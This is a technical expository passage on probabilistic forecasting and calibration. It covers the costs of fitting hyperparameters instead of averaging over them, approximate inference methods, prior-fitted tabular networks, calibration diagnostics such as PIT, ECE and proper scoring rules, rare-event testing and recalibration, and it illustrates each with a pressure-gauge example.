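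The loss can be large when two different settings fit about equally well. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a typical pair, one with a long length-scale and a lot of noise and the other with a short length-scale and little noise. Suppose one setting gives the vessel's pressure under a new operating condition a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and an equally plausible setting gives 120 and 15. The chance of passing 130 is about one in a billion under the first setting and 25% under the second, so the full forecast is their average, 12.6%. If an optimizer selected only the first setting because it came out very slightly more probable, the forecast would be one in a billion.

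According to the textbook, maximizing the marginal likelihood usually estimates the length-scale and noise reliably. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains when it does not. The theory behind maximum likelihood assumes a lot of data, and data quickly become sparse as the number of input dimensions grows. The optimizer can also stop at a poor local optimum, which particularly affects the noise estimate. Finally, the method finds the best settings for the chosen kernel but gives no direct sign when the kernel itself is wrong.

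*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measures the effect on a simulated buckling problem with four inputs and little noise. With 40 data points, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.174 standard deviations of the outcome. Its 95% intervals were only 0.044 wide on average, so the typical error was about eight times their half-width. With 160 points, the typical error fell to 0.016 and most of the problem disappeared.

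More data may not always remove the error from fitting a hyperparameter instead of averaging over it. If one averages over the amplitude σ_f alone, the forecast is a Student-t distribution, and *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) notes that it becomes indistinguishable from the forecast with a fitted σ_f as data accumulate. For the length-scale, however, Hadji and Szabó (2019) prove in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* that fitting by marginal likelihood gives overconfident credible sets (sets meant to contain the function with a stated probability) for a large class of true functions. The coverage of these sets falls to zero as data accumulate, according to a summary in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025). Under extra conditions,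 enlarging the sets by a logarithmic factor restores coverage. The theorem does not show that averaging over length-scales would also work.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws parameter values from the posterior without a formula for it. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, starts at some value θ and proposes a random nearby value θ′. It moves to θ′ with probability min(1, r), where r is the posterior density at θ′ divided by the density at θ, and otherwise stays at θ. Computing r requires only the prior and the likelihood, because the unknown scaling constant cancels. After many steps, the chain has spent time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Averaging the model's forecasts over the visited values gives the posterior predictive distribution.

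The result becomes exact as the chain grows, but estimating the probability of a rare event takes many draws. Ten thousand independent simulated gauge readings would estimate the 2.6% with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, but they would usually contain no examples of an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Averaging the exact tail probability under each sampled θ, instead of counting simulated outcomes, helps. A more serious failure occurs when the posterior has several peaks and the chain never leaves one of them, which is why people run several chains from different starting points.

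Lalchand and Rasmussen averaged over Gaussian process hyperparameters using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. On a carbon dioxide record, where the model had to extrapolate far beyond the data, averaging reduced the typical error from 4.23 with fitted values to 2.37. The fitted model's intervals were too narrow, but the averaged model's intervals contained the later observations. Averaging also reduced the error on airline passenger numbers from 21.1 to 16.5, although for that small dataset the priors for most hyperparameters were centred on the fitted values. It did not change the error on a nearly linear wine dataset.

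Each step of the chain requires inverting a new n × n matrix for a Gaussian process, or going through all the data for a neural network. Samplers for large networks therefore estimate the slope from small batches of data, which saves time but adds error.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that is centered at the posterior's highest point and matches the curvature of the log density there. Computing it takes one optimization to find that point, plus the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For large networks, people approximate that matrix as well.

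The Laplace approximation uses only information from the posterior's peak, so it misses any skew, heavy tail or second peak. The gauge's standard deviation σ has a skewed posterior, because five readings rule out very small values much more firmly than very large ones. Even when applied to log σ, which is less skewed, the approximation gives a 0.56% chance of exceeding 130, about a fifth of the exact figure.

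The result also depends on how the parameter is written. After 20 trials without a failure, the posterior for the component's failure rate is highest at zero, the edge of its range, where no bell curve fits. If the rate is written as log-odds, the posterior has a proper peak, and a bell curve fitted there gives a 6.8% chance of failure on the next trial. The exact answer is 4.5%, so the approximation errs on the side of caution here.

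### Variational inference

Variational inference also replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, but it chooses q by optimizing over a family of distributions. It usually minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior, with the average taken over values drawn from q. The optimization does not require the unknown scaling constant either, and it can use small batches of data, so the method suits large models.

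The divergence is averaged over draws from q, which makes it the reversed form. This form penalizes an overly narrow distribution only lightly, so q is usually too narrow. The standard "mean-field" family worsens this by treating parameters as independent. If two parameters have a joint normal posterior with correlation ρ, the best independent fit gives each one only 1 − ρ² of its true variance, which is 19% when ρ is 0.9.

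For the gauge, fitting independent normal distributions to the mean and log σ gives these results:

| Method | Variance of the gauge's mean | Chance of passing 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 0.135% |
| Laplace | 16 | 0.56% |
| Variational, normal family | 20 | 1.4% |
| Exact | 40 | 2.6% |

The independence assumption adds no error here because the mean and log σ are uncorrelated in the posterior. All of the error comes from the approximation's normal shape, and more computation would not reduce it.

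An approximation sometimes loses little. In Lalchand and Rasmussen's tests on the carbon dioxide record, the typical error was 2.37 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 2.56 with a variational family that allows correlations, and 2.74 with the mean-field variational family. The variational forecasts had narrower intervals than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's but gave the test data higher average log density.

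### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Dropout sampling continues to do this at prediction time, running the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and using the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this can count as a form of variational inference. Dropout sampling needs no extra training, but it takes more passes through the network for each prediction.

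The spread of predictions under dropout depends on the dropout rate as well as on the data. In a model with a single weight and a dropout rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the predictions is a third of their mean, whether the model was trained on ten cases or ten million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, so the rate needs tuning before the spread is a useful measure of that uncertainty.

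A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that start from different random weights and are trained on the same data. The forecast is the average of their predicted distributions. With five networks, training and prediction take five times as much computation as with one. The networks tend to agree near the training data and disagree away from it, so disagreement is a useful warning that an input is unfamiliar, but they are not guaranteed to be a sample from the posterior. An ensemble would add nothing for the gauge, because the likelihood has only one peak. Every network would end at the same mean and standard deviation, and the average would be a plug-in prediction.

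Later comparisons build on two older studies of image and text classifiers. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the larger, more accurate networks of the time were more overconfident than older, smaller ones. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, removed much of the overconfidence. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this method and others, including deep ensembles, on data increasingly different from the training data. Calibration got worse for every method, but deep ensembles performed best overall.

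### Networks that output the predictive distribution directly

A prior-fitted network makes predictions without computing a posterior. Its developers write a simulator that draws a random rule from a prior and generates a dataset from it. The network receives some of the rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the others. The penalty for each prediction is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability or density the network gave the actual outcome y. Training repeats this over a very large number of simulated datasets. For a real dataset, the network takes all the labelled rows as input and outputs a predictive distribution in one pass, without changing its weights.

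Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) explain in *TabCUQ* why training a network on simulated data works. The average penalty equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's forecast from the posterior predictive distribution under the simulator's prior, so the best possible network outputs that distribution. For example, suppose a simulator draws a failure rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and then generates 21 trials. Among runs whose first 20 trials all succeed, the last trial fails 1 time in 22. A network that learns from enough of these runs will output a failure probability of 1/22 without computing a posterior. A real network may fall short because of its limited size, finite training or imperfect optimization.

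The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. The first version handled about 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developer, Prior Labs, gives a limit of a million rows with up to 200 features. The simulator's prior sets the assumptions about the data, as the kernel does in a Gaussian process. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that the network's calibration carries over only to tasks that this prior captures adequately.

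Johnson and colleagues' comparison of TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes shows how much the prior matters. They scored 95% intervals by their width plus a penalty for outcomes outside them, so lower scores are better. On the buckling problem with 40 points, TabPFN scored 0.66 and the Gaussian process 1.57. TabPFN's point predictions were less accurate, but its intervals were wide enough for its errors. On Griewank, a smooth test function with 40 inputs, the Gaussian process scored 0.05 and TabPFN 0.97 with 1,600 points. The Gaussian process took 14 minutes on an ordinary processor, while TabPFN took 2 minutes on the same processor or 5 seconds on a graphics card. On another function, Rosenbrock, with the same number of inputs and points, TabPFN scored 1.07 and the Gaussian process 2.00.

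These networks mostly did well in the largest recent test, *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compared 11 pretrained tabular models, including TabPFN 3.5, with older methods on 241 datasets. For numerical outcomes, the pretrained models' 90% intervals usually contained close to 90% of outcomes and were narrower than those of the older methods. Every model's coverage was lower in the part of the data it covered worst, but only slightly for TabPFN 3.5 and two others. Averaging 32 runs instead of using one improved median accuracy for all 11 classifiers but improved one measure of calibration for only five. Coverage errors tended to be larger when there were few training rows per feature, and good point predictions did not reliably indicate good calibration.

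De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, reached a less favourable conclusion on 112 classification datasets. They turned each model's probabilities into sets of possible classes that contained the true class 90% of the time on average. They then grouped the cases by set size and recorded this percentage, called coverage, for the worst group. It was about 50% for four pretrained models and 54% for boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. The figures were 61% and 84% on 20 noisy synthetic datasets. The difference on real data is small, and a worst-group score is unstable when the group has few cases. The pretrained models were also older than the best ones in Zhao and colleagues' test. Still, the synthetic result is a good reason to check these models separately on noisy data.

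Shi and colleagues found another weakness with small samples. They drew 20 samples of 100 rows from data on 8,754 protein mutations and used TabPFN 2.6 to estimate one mutation's average effect on stability. Six estimates were positive and 14 were negative. Estimates can also be biased in the same direction across samples, much as a strong prior pulls estimates toward itself. On seven real tasks, 95% confidence intervals that ignored this bias contained a reference value from much larger samples only 61% to 84% of the time. These intervals were for an average, not the next outcome, so a network with good predictive coverage can still be unreliable for determining whether an average effect is positive.

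### Large networks and language models

Replacing only the last step of a large network, and leaving the rest unchanged, can improve its probabilities. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) used TabPFN as that last step, applying it to the numerical representations that large pretrained networks produce from several kinds of data. Across the tests, TabPFN had the best average rank on both calibration-related measures, while logistic regression was slightly more accurate. TabPFN's calibration was worse when it received all the dimensions of the representation instead of a reduced set, such as 96.

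Language models and the agents built on them can also state their confidence in words or numbers, without explicitly averaging over a posterior. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well the ratings separated successes from failures, generally improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Discrimination matters because an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Faulty benchmarks can make agents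 look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 customer-service tasks with known errors, measured calibration improved markedly. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a problem specific to agents, in which an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can affect every later step and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result.

### Correcting an approximation for the loss at stake

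How much an approximation matters depends on the decision. All four rows of the gauge table give a mean reading of 100, so any of them would serve someone who needs only the mean. For the vessel, where the system should stop above 1%, the Laplace approximation leads to the wrong action and the variational approximation to the right one. Minimizing expected loss is guaranteed to give the best action only under the exact posterior, and the methods above approximate it without considering which errors will lead to large losses.

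Loss-calibrated methods are designed to fix this by building the loss into the approximation. Earlier versions changed the posterior itself, so a computationally intensive calculation had to be repeated whenever the loss function changed. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, instead train a second network to adjust the finished predictions. Its objective rewards a low expected loss for the chosen actions and penalizes divergence from the original forecast. On rotated photographs, where the system could refer a case to an expert, the corrected forecasts gave lower average loss than the uncorrected ones at every referral cost tested. On a small synthetic problem, the improvement was well within the variation between runs.

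The second network is trained on unlabelled cases, which provide no new evidence about where the original forecast was wrong. Its objective also favours outcomes in which the chosen action does well. With a fully flexible correction and losses measured relative to the maximum of 100, applying it to the vessel's Laplace forecast lowers the forecast probability of harm from 0.56% to about 0.2%, and the system still continues. The adjusted numbers are meant for choosing actions and should not be used as estimates of the probability of harm. When an approximation has lost part of a tail, the remedy is to compute that tail more accurately, for instance by sampling, or to compare the forecasts with labelled outcomes.

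## How calibration is checked

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. The vessel's next reading has a 0.135% chance of passing 130 under the plug-in forecast and a 2.6% chance under the predictive one, so passing 130 is unlikely but possible under both. Checking calibration takes many forecasts and their outcomes. Under Simeone's strict definition, the outcomes of all cases that receive the same predictive distribution must follow that distribution. Few cases receive exactly the same forecast, so in practice people check weaker properties that let them pool different forecasts.

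### Interval coverage

For a numerical outcome, the simplest check is to state a 90% interval for each case and count how many outcomes fall inside. Suppose 168 of 200 do, so coverage is 84%. If every outcome had a 90% chance of falling inside and the cases were independent, coverage over 200 cases would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. The shortfall of 6 points is about 2.8 standard errors, and a result this low would occur about 0.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow or badly centred, although the true coverage could plausibly be from 79% to 89%. If 42 of 50 outcomes fell inside, coverage would also be 84%, but the shortfall would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

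Suppose a factory forecasts each gauge's next reading from five earlier ones. A plug-in 90% interval extends 1.645 sample standard deviations either side of the sample mean. If readings are normal, it will contain the next reading only about 79% of the time, whatever the true means and standard deviations, while an interval from the Student-t forecast will contain it 90% of the time. With 200 gauges, the plug-in's expected shortfall is about five standard errors, so comparing the observed coverage with 90% would almost always reveal it.

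Prediction intervals can have correct coverage at one level but not at another. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) evaluates 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border. The 90% intervals from a standard time-series method contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals were too wide and contained 55.6%.

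It also helps to count the misses above and below the intervals separately, since an operator may be worried about high pressure in particular. In the first example, 32 outcomes fell outside the intervals. If all 32 were above them, the rate of high outcomes would be 16%, over three times the intended 5%.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks calibration at all levels at once. An outcome's PIT value is the probability the forecast gave to results at or below that outcome. A gauge reading of 130 has a PIT value of 0.99865 under the plug-in forecast and 0.974 under the Student-t forecast. If the forecasts are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10% quantiles, 20% below their 20% quantiles, and so on, so the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

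To run the check, one computes the PIT value for each case and draws a histogram. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, the middle 18 bars together give the coverage of the central 90% interval. The histogram's shape suggests what is wrong:

- A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in both tails. For the factory's plug-in forecasts, the lowest and highest tenths would each contain about 15% of the outcomes, and the two middle tenths about 8.6% each.
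- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide.
- A slope means that they are biased. If the bars rise to the right, outcomes tend to be higher than forecast.

A U shape can also come from forecasts that are too high in some cases and too low in others, so plotting different kinds of case separately is useful. Some unevenness is noise. With 200 cases and 20 bins, each bar has 10 cases on average, and counts from 4 to 16 are unremarkable. For small samples, a plot of the cumulative share of PIT values is easier to read than a histogram.

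Many methods produce a sample of simulated outcomes instead of a formula. One can then check calibration using the real outcome's rank among the simulated ones. Weather forecasters do this with ensembles, which are sets of simulations started from slightly different estimates of the current weather.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The usual plot for yes/no events is a reliability diagram. It groups cases into bins by their stated probability and plots the share of cases in each bin where the event occurred against the bin's average stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones indicate overconfidence.

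Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₖ is the number in bin k, ȳₖ is the share of those in which the event happened, and p̄ₖ is their average stated probability. Suppose 100 forecasts average 90% and 80 of the events happen, while another 100 average 30% and 32 happen. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.06. The bins can either span equal ranges of probability or hold equal numbers of cases (*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, 2022). *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that weights each bin by its width instead of its number of cases.

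Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on the bins. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance differences between the stated probabilities and the event frequencies will produce an ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.10 with a hundred. Wide bins reduce this noise but can hide real errors. If events given a 62% chance happen 68% of the time, and equally many events given a 68% chance happen 62% of the time, a bin containing just these two groups shows no error because its average forecast and its event frequency are both 65%.

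Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that more data will not solve the problem if the bins become narrower and the number of cases in each stays bounded. The expected error then stays above a fixed positive number even for perfect forecasts. In their simulations with 16 cases per bin, perfectly calibrated and miscalibrated forecasts had similar scores. They also scored an image classifier on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the full collection, the measure was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, but for individual classes of about 1,300 images it varied enormously with the number of bins. (The classifier had been trained on these images, so the example says little about its calibration on new ones.)

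Their alternative needs no bins. One sorts the cases by stated probability, from s₁ to sₙ, and writes rⱼ = 1 if event j happened and 0 if it did not. The cumulative difference after k cases is

Cₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (rⱼ − sⱼ)

On a plot of Cₖ against k/n, the slope over any stretch is the average difference between the outcomes and the forecast probabilities, so good calibration gives a nearly flat line. Two summaries of miscalibration are the line's largest distance from zero and the difference between its highest and lowest points. Under perfect calibration, the largest distance averages about 1.25σ in large samples, where σ is at most 1/(2√n), so this average shrinks toward zero as n grows. For the 1,300 pictures of night snakes, the largest distance was 0.081, or 6.6σ, far more than chance would produce.

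The cumulative measure is better for testing whether miscalibration exists. But both it and the ordinary ECE count every case equally, so an error confined to the riskiest 1% of cases can add at most 0.01 to either. Those cases may be the ones that matter in a safety system, so they need a separate check.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution can't lower the expected penalty by stating a different one, and strictly proper if stating a different one always raises the expected penalty.

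The Brier score for a yes/no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The absolute error |p − y| looks just as reasonable but is not proper. For a harm with a true probability of 5%, stating 5% has an expected absolute error of 0.095, while stating 0% has an expected error of 0.05. Developers who selected models by this measure would favour ones that deny small risks.

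The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability or density that the forecast gave to the outcome y. Prior-fitted networks are trained with the same penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that meteorologists call it the ignorance score. A forecast's expected score exceeds the best possible one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the direction Aitchison used. With natural logarithms, a gauge reading of 100 has a penalty of 3.22 under the plug-in forecast and 3.37 under the Student-t forecast, while a reading of 130 has penalties of 7.72 and 6.01. The plug-in forecast scores slightly better on typical readings and much worse on extreme ones.

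The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. Suppose a harm has a true probability of 1% and the forecast is 0.1%. This error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, but it raises the expected logarithmic score by a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. This sensitivity also means that a few cases can dominate the average logarithmic score. If a forecast gives a component zero probability of failing and the component fails, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty is 1.

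For numerical outcomes there is also the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The bracket is 1 when y ≤ x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first form is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", integrated over every threshold x. The second form makes the score easy to estimate from simulated outcomes. CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. Gneiting and colleagues describe it as more robust than the logarithmic score. CRPS is less useful for comparing forecasts of rare extremes, because small errors in tail probabilities hardly affect it.

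### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, like that of the agent that reports 80% confidence on every task. A system that gave every vessel the fleet's average risk would stop all of them or none, because its forecasts wouldn't distinguish high-risk vessels from low-risk ones.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to test how misleading the PIT can be. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μ, where μ varies between cases and follows a standard normal distribution. The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster averages the ideal forecast with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The last forecaster, based on an example by the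 meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chooses at random between three flawed forecasts: one with a mean 0.5 too high, one with a mean 0.5 too low, and one with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

All four PIT histograms are essentially flat. The other measures are:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
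| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

Coverage does not distinguish these forecasters, but the ideal forecaster ranks first on interval width and both scores. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, with the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated. A narrow interval is useful only if outcomes fall inside it as often as stated. Proper scores reward calibration and sharpness together, so they are suitable for ranking methods.

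But a flat PIT histogram isn't a strong enough condition for this aim. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that meet this condition but have a smaller average variance than the true distributions. They suggest a further check, comparing the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster fail this check, while the climatological forecaster passes.

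### Checking the code, the model and the forecasts

A model of the gauge could have correct code and reproduce its original readings well, but still forecast badly because the gauge has since drifted. People often confuse the tests for correct code, fit to the original readings, and forecast quality.

Simulation-based calibration tests the code. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) give the procedure:

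1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the code on the simulated data to get, say, 999 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of those draws are below the value from step 1.

Over many repetitions, these counts should be spread evenly from 0 to 999. As with PIT values, the histogram is U-shaped when the computed posteriors are too narrow and hump-shaped when they are too wide. Spikes at both ends can also mean that successive draws from a Markov chain are too similar. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions per bar. A single simulation would show little, because the true value will sometimes fall far out in the tail of a correct posterior and will usually fall within one that faulty code has made too wide.

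Code can contain errors even when the histogram is perfectly flat. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that each parameter can pass on its own while the code gets the relationship between parameters wrong. In an extreme case, code that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass, since the true values also come from the prior. Ranking the likelihood of the data under each draw would expose this error. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) is mainly about choosing what to rank.

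The original procedure also tests the code on datasets typical of the prior, which may differ greatly from the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) instead tests it on datasets similar to the real one. The method draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates further data from each, and refits the model to the real and simulated data together (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025). This still tests only the computation, because the simulated data come from the model itself.

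A posterior predictive check tests whether a model can reproduce the data it was fitted to. The analyst simulates many datasets from the posterior predictive distribution and compares a feature of each, such as its largest value, with the same feature of the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the feature is at least as large as in the real data.

Using the data twice, first to fit the model and then to judge it, weakens this check. Suppose the chosen feature is the mean of the five gauge readings. The simulated means will be centred on 100, because the model was fitted to readings with that mean, so the p-value will be 50% whatever the readings were. Other features give less extreme results, but *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) explains that the p-values tend to stay away from 0 and 1, so the check often misses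 a wrong model.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) shows this with a regression that has 50 observations and 100 coefficients. When the prior on the coefficients is very wide, the model fits noise and its estimates are poor. The posterior predictive check does not reject this model, but the paper's holdout check does. It fits the model to part of the data and compares simulated datasets with the rest. Moran and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of features and in large samples, the holdout check's p-values are uniform when the model is right, so rejecting models with p-values below 0.05 rejects a correct model 5% of the time. Adjusting the ordinary check's p-values to be uniform doesn't make it as good at detecting a wrong model. The holdout check leaves less data for fitting, which matters when there are only five readings.

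A model can pass a check on held-out data even if some of its assumptions are wrong. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, simulated data from hidden variables that formed two clusters, then fitted a model that assumed the variables followed a single bell curve. Data generated from the bell curve failed a holdout check, but data generated from a re-estimated distribution of those variables passed. The check used only the overall mean, so it could have missed other faults.

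Posterior predictive checks are easy to run and useful for finding obvious problems, but only outcomes that were not used to build the model can test its forecasts. For a system that runs over time, those should be later outcomes, since a random split mixes old and new conditions and can hide drift. If forecasts look several steps ahead and overlap, one disturbance can affect several neighbouring cases, and standard errors that assume independent cases will be too small.

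### Rare, severe outcomes

Suppose a system estimates a 0.1% chance of a harmful exceedance per case, and a test of 300 cases contains none. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 4.9% chance of seeing none. The test therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit is ten times the system's estimate.

The 95% upper bound p on the exceedance rate after n cases without an exceedance solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. Bounding the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an exceedance, or about 4,700 if one occurs. Bounding it below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without one. These figures assume independent cases from the conditions in which the system will operate. If the risk has to be checked separately under ten operating conditions, 3,000 cases split evenly provide only 300 for each.

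A test can reveal overconfidence much sooner. If the plug-in rate of 0.135% were correct, 200 gauge readings would contain 0.27 exceedances on average and three or more only about 0.3% of the time, so three exceedances would be strong evidence against the forecast. A test of this size can therefore show that a tail probability is badly wrong, but it is too small to confirm that one is very low. Waiting for three exceedances is also too dangerous if a single one could destroy the vessel.

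An alternative is to test a milder event that happens more often, such as a reading above the forecast's 95% quantile. In 300 cases there should be about 15 of these. But extrapolating from this quantile to the dangerous limit requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. A normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom can share the same centre and the same 95% quantile. The probability of a reading more than three of the normal's standard deviations above the centre is then 0.135% under the normal and about 0.9% under the Student-t. A test at the 95% quantile would not distinguish the two distributions, although they would lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5%.

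A good calibration score on a few hundred cases is mostly evidence about ordinary outcomes rather than severe ones. The predicted probability of a disaster still depends largely on the model and prior, so engineers need other reasons to trust them, such as knowledge of the physical process or records from many similar machines.

### Recalibration

When a check finds miscalibration, one can correct the model's predicted probabilities without changing the model. One uses labelled cases that the model was not trained on to learn a rule that converts each predicted probability into a better calibrated one.

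Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's calibration by dividing its raw scores by a single number, T. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) explains that a T above 1 makes overconfident predictions less extreme, while a T below 1 makes underconfident ones more extreme. With two classes, this means dividing the log-odds by T. When T is 2, a stated 99% becomes 91% and a stated 0.1% becomes 3.1%. The ranking of the classes does not change. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective method they tried, despite being the simplest. But the choice of T depends mainly on ordinary cases, and the same T is applied to extreme probabilities, where there may be almost no outcomes to test the corrections.

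Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability never means a lower risk. The method sorts the cases from lowest to highest stated probability and starts with each case as its own group. If a group has a lower event frequency than the group before it, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. Each group's frequency becomes the corrected probability for its range. If the 300 lowest-ranked cases contain no events, their corrected probability is exactly zero, which is the same mistake the plug-in forecast makes after 20 trials without a failure.

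No recalibration method is best everywhere. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of them in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, each pairing a dataset with a model. Smooth corrections generally did better than ones based on bins, and problems with many classes needed methods designed for them. The paper ranked the methods by proper scores because ECE is unreliable for comparisons and doesn't measure whether a correction has made the model worse at telling classes apart.

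The best method also depends on the kind of error. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which telephone customers will leave, some of them trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five. Temperature scaling failed on the weighted tree models, whose probabilities clustered around two values. With two classes, temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it cannot shift all the probabilities in one direction. Platt scaling can do this because it adds a constant to the rescaled log-odds. It halved the ECE of the worst-calibrated models but made an already well-calibrated model slightly worse. More flexible methods carry a greater risk of making predictions worse. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), standard methods with more parameters worsened the logarithmic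 score on more datasets, because they overfitted the small sets used for recalibration. Penalizing complexity largely prevented this.

A forecaster can use PIT values to recalibrate numerical forecasts. For the factory's gauges, about 15% of the plug-in forecasts' PIT values are below 0.10, so the forecaster would relabel the 10% quantile as the 15% quantile. Conformal prediction also uses held-out outcomes, but it uses them to build sets with a chosen average coverage.

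All these recalibration methods need fresh labelled data, and checking the result takes another fresh set. A model usually fits its training cases too well, so recalibrating on them would miss the overconfidence that appears on new cases. Checking the correction on the cases used to learn it is also misleading. Isotonic regression, for example, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on its own recalibration set if its groups serve as the bins.

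Labelled data can also go out of date. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a proposal for medical decision support, notes that temperature scaling and isotonic regression depend on the data used to fit them and can get worse when conditions change. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies this problem in camera-controlled cars, using a system that forecasts future images and estimates the probability that the car will stay on the track. Small errors in the forecast images build up, so the safety predictor receives images increasingly unlike its training data and loses calibration. Mao and colleagues adapt the predictor to the new images without labels by reducing the entropy of its predictions, and report far fewer false positives under changed conditions. Reducing entropy makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, so checking their calibration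 still requires labelled outcomes from the new conditions.

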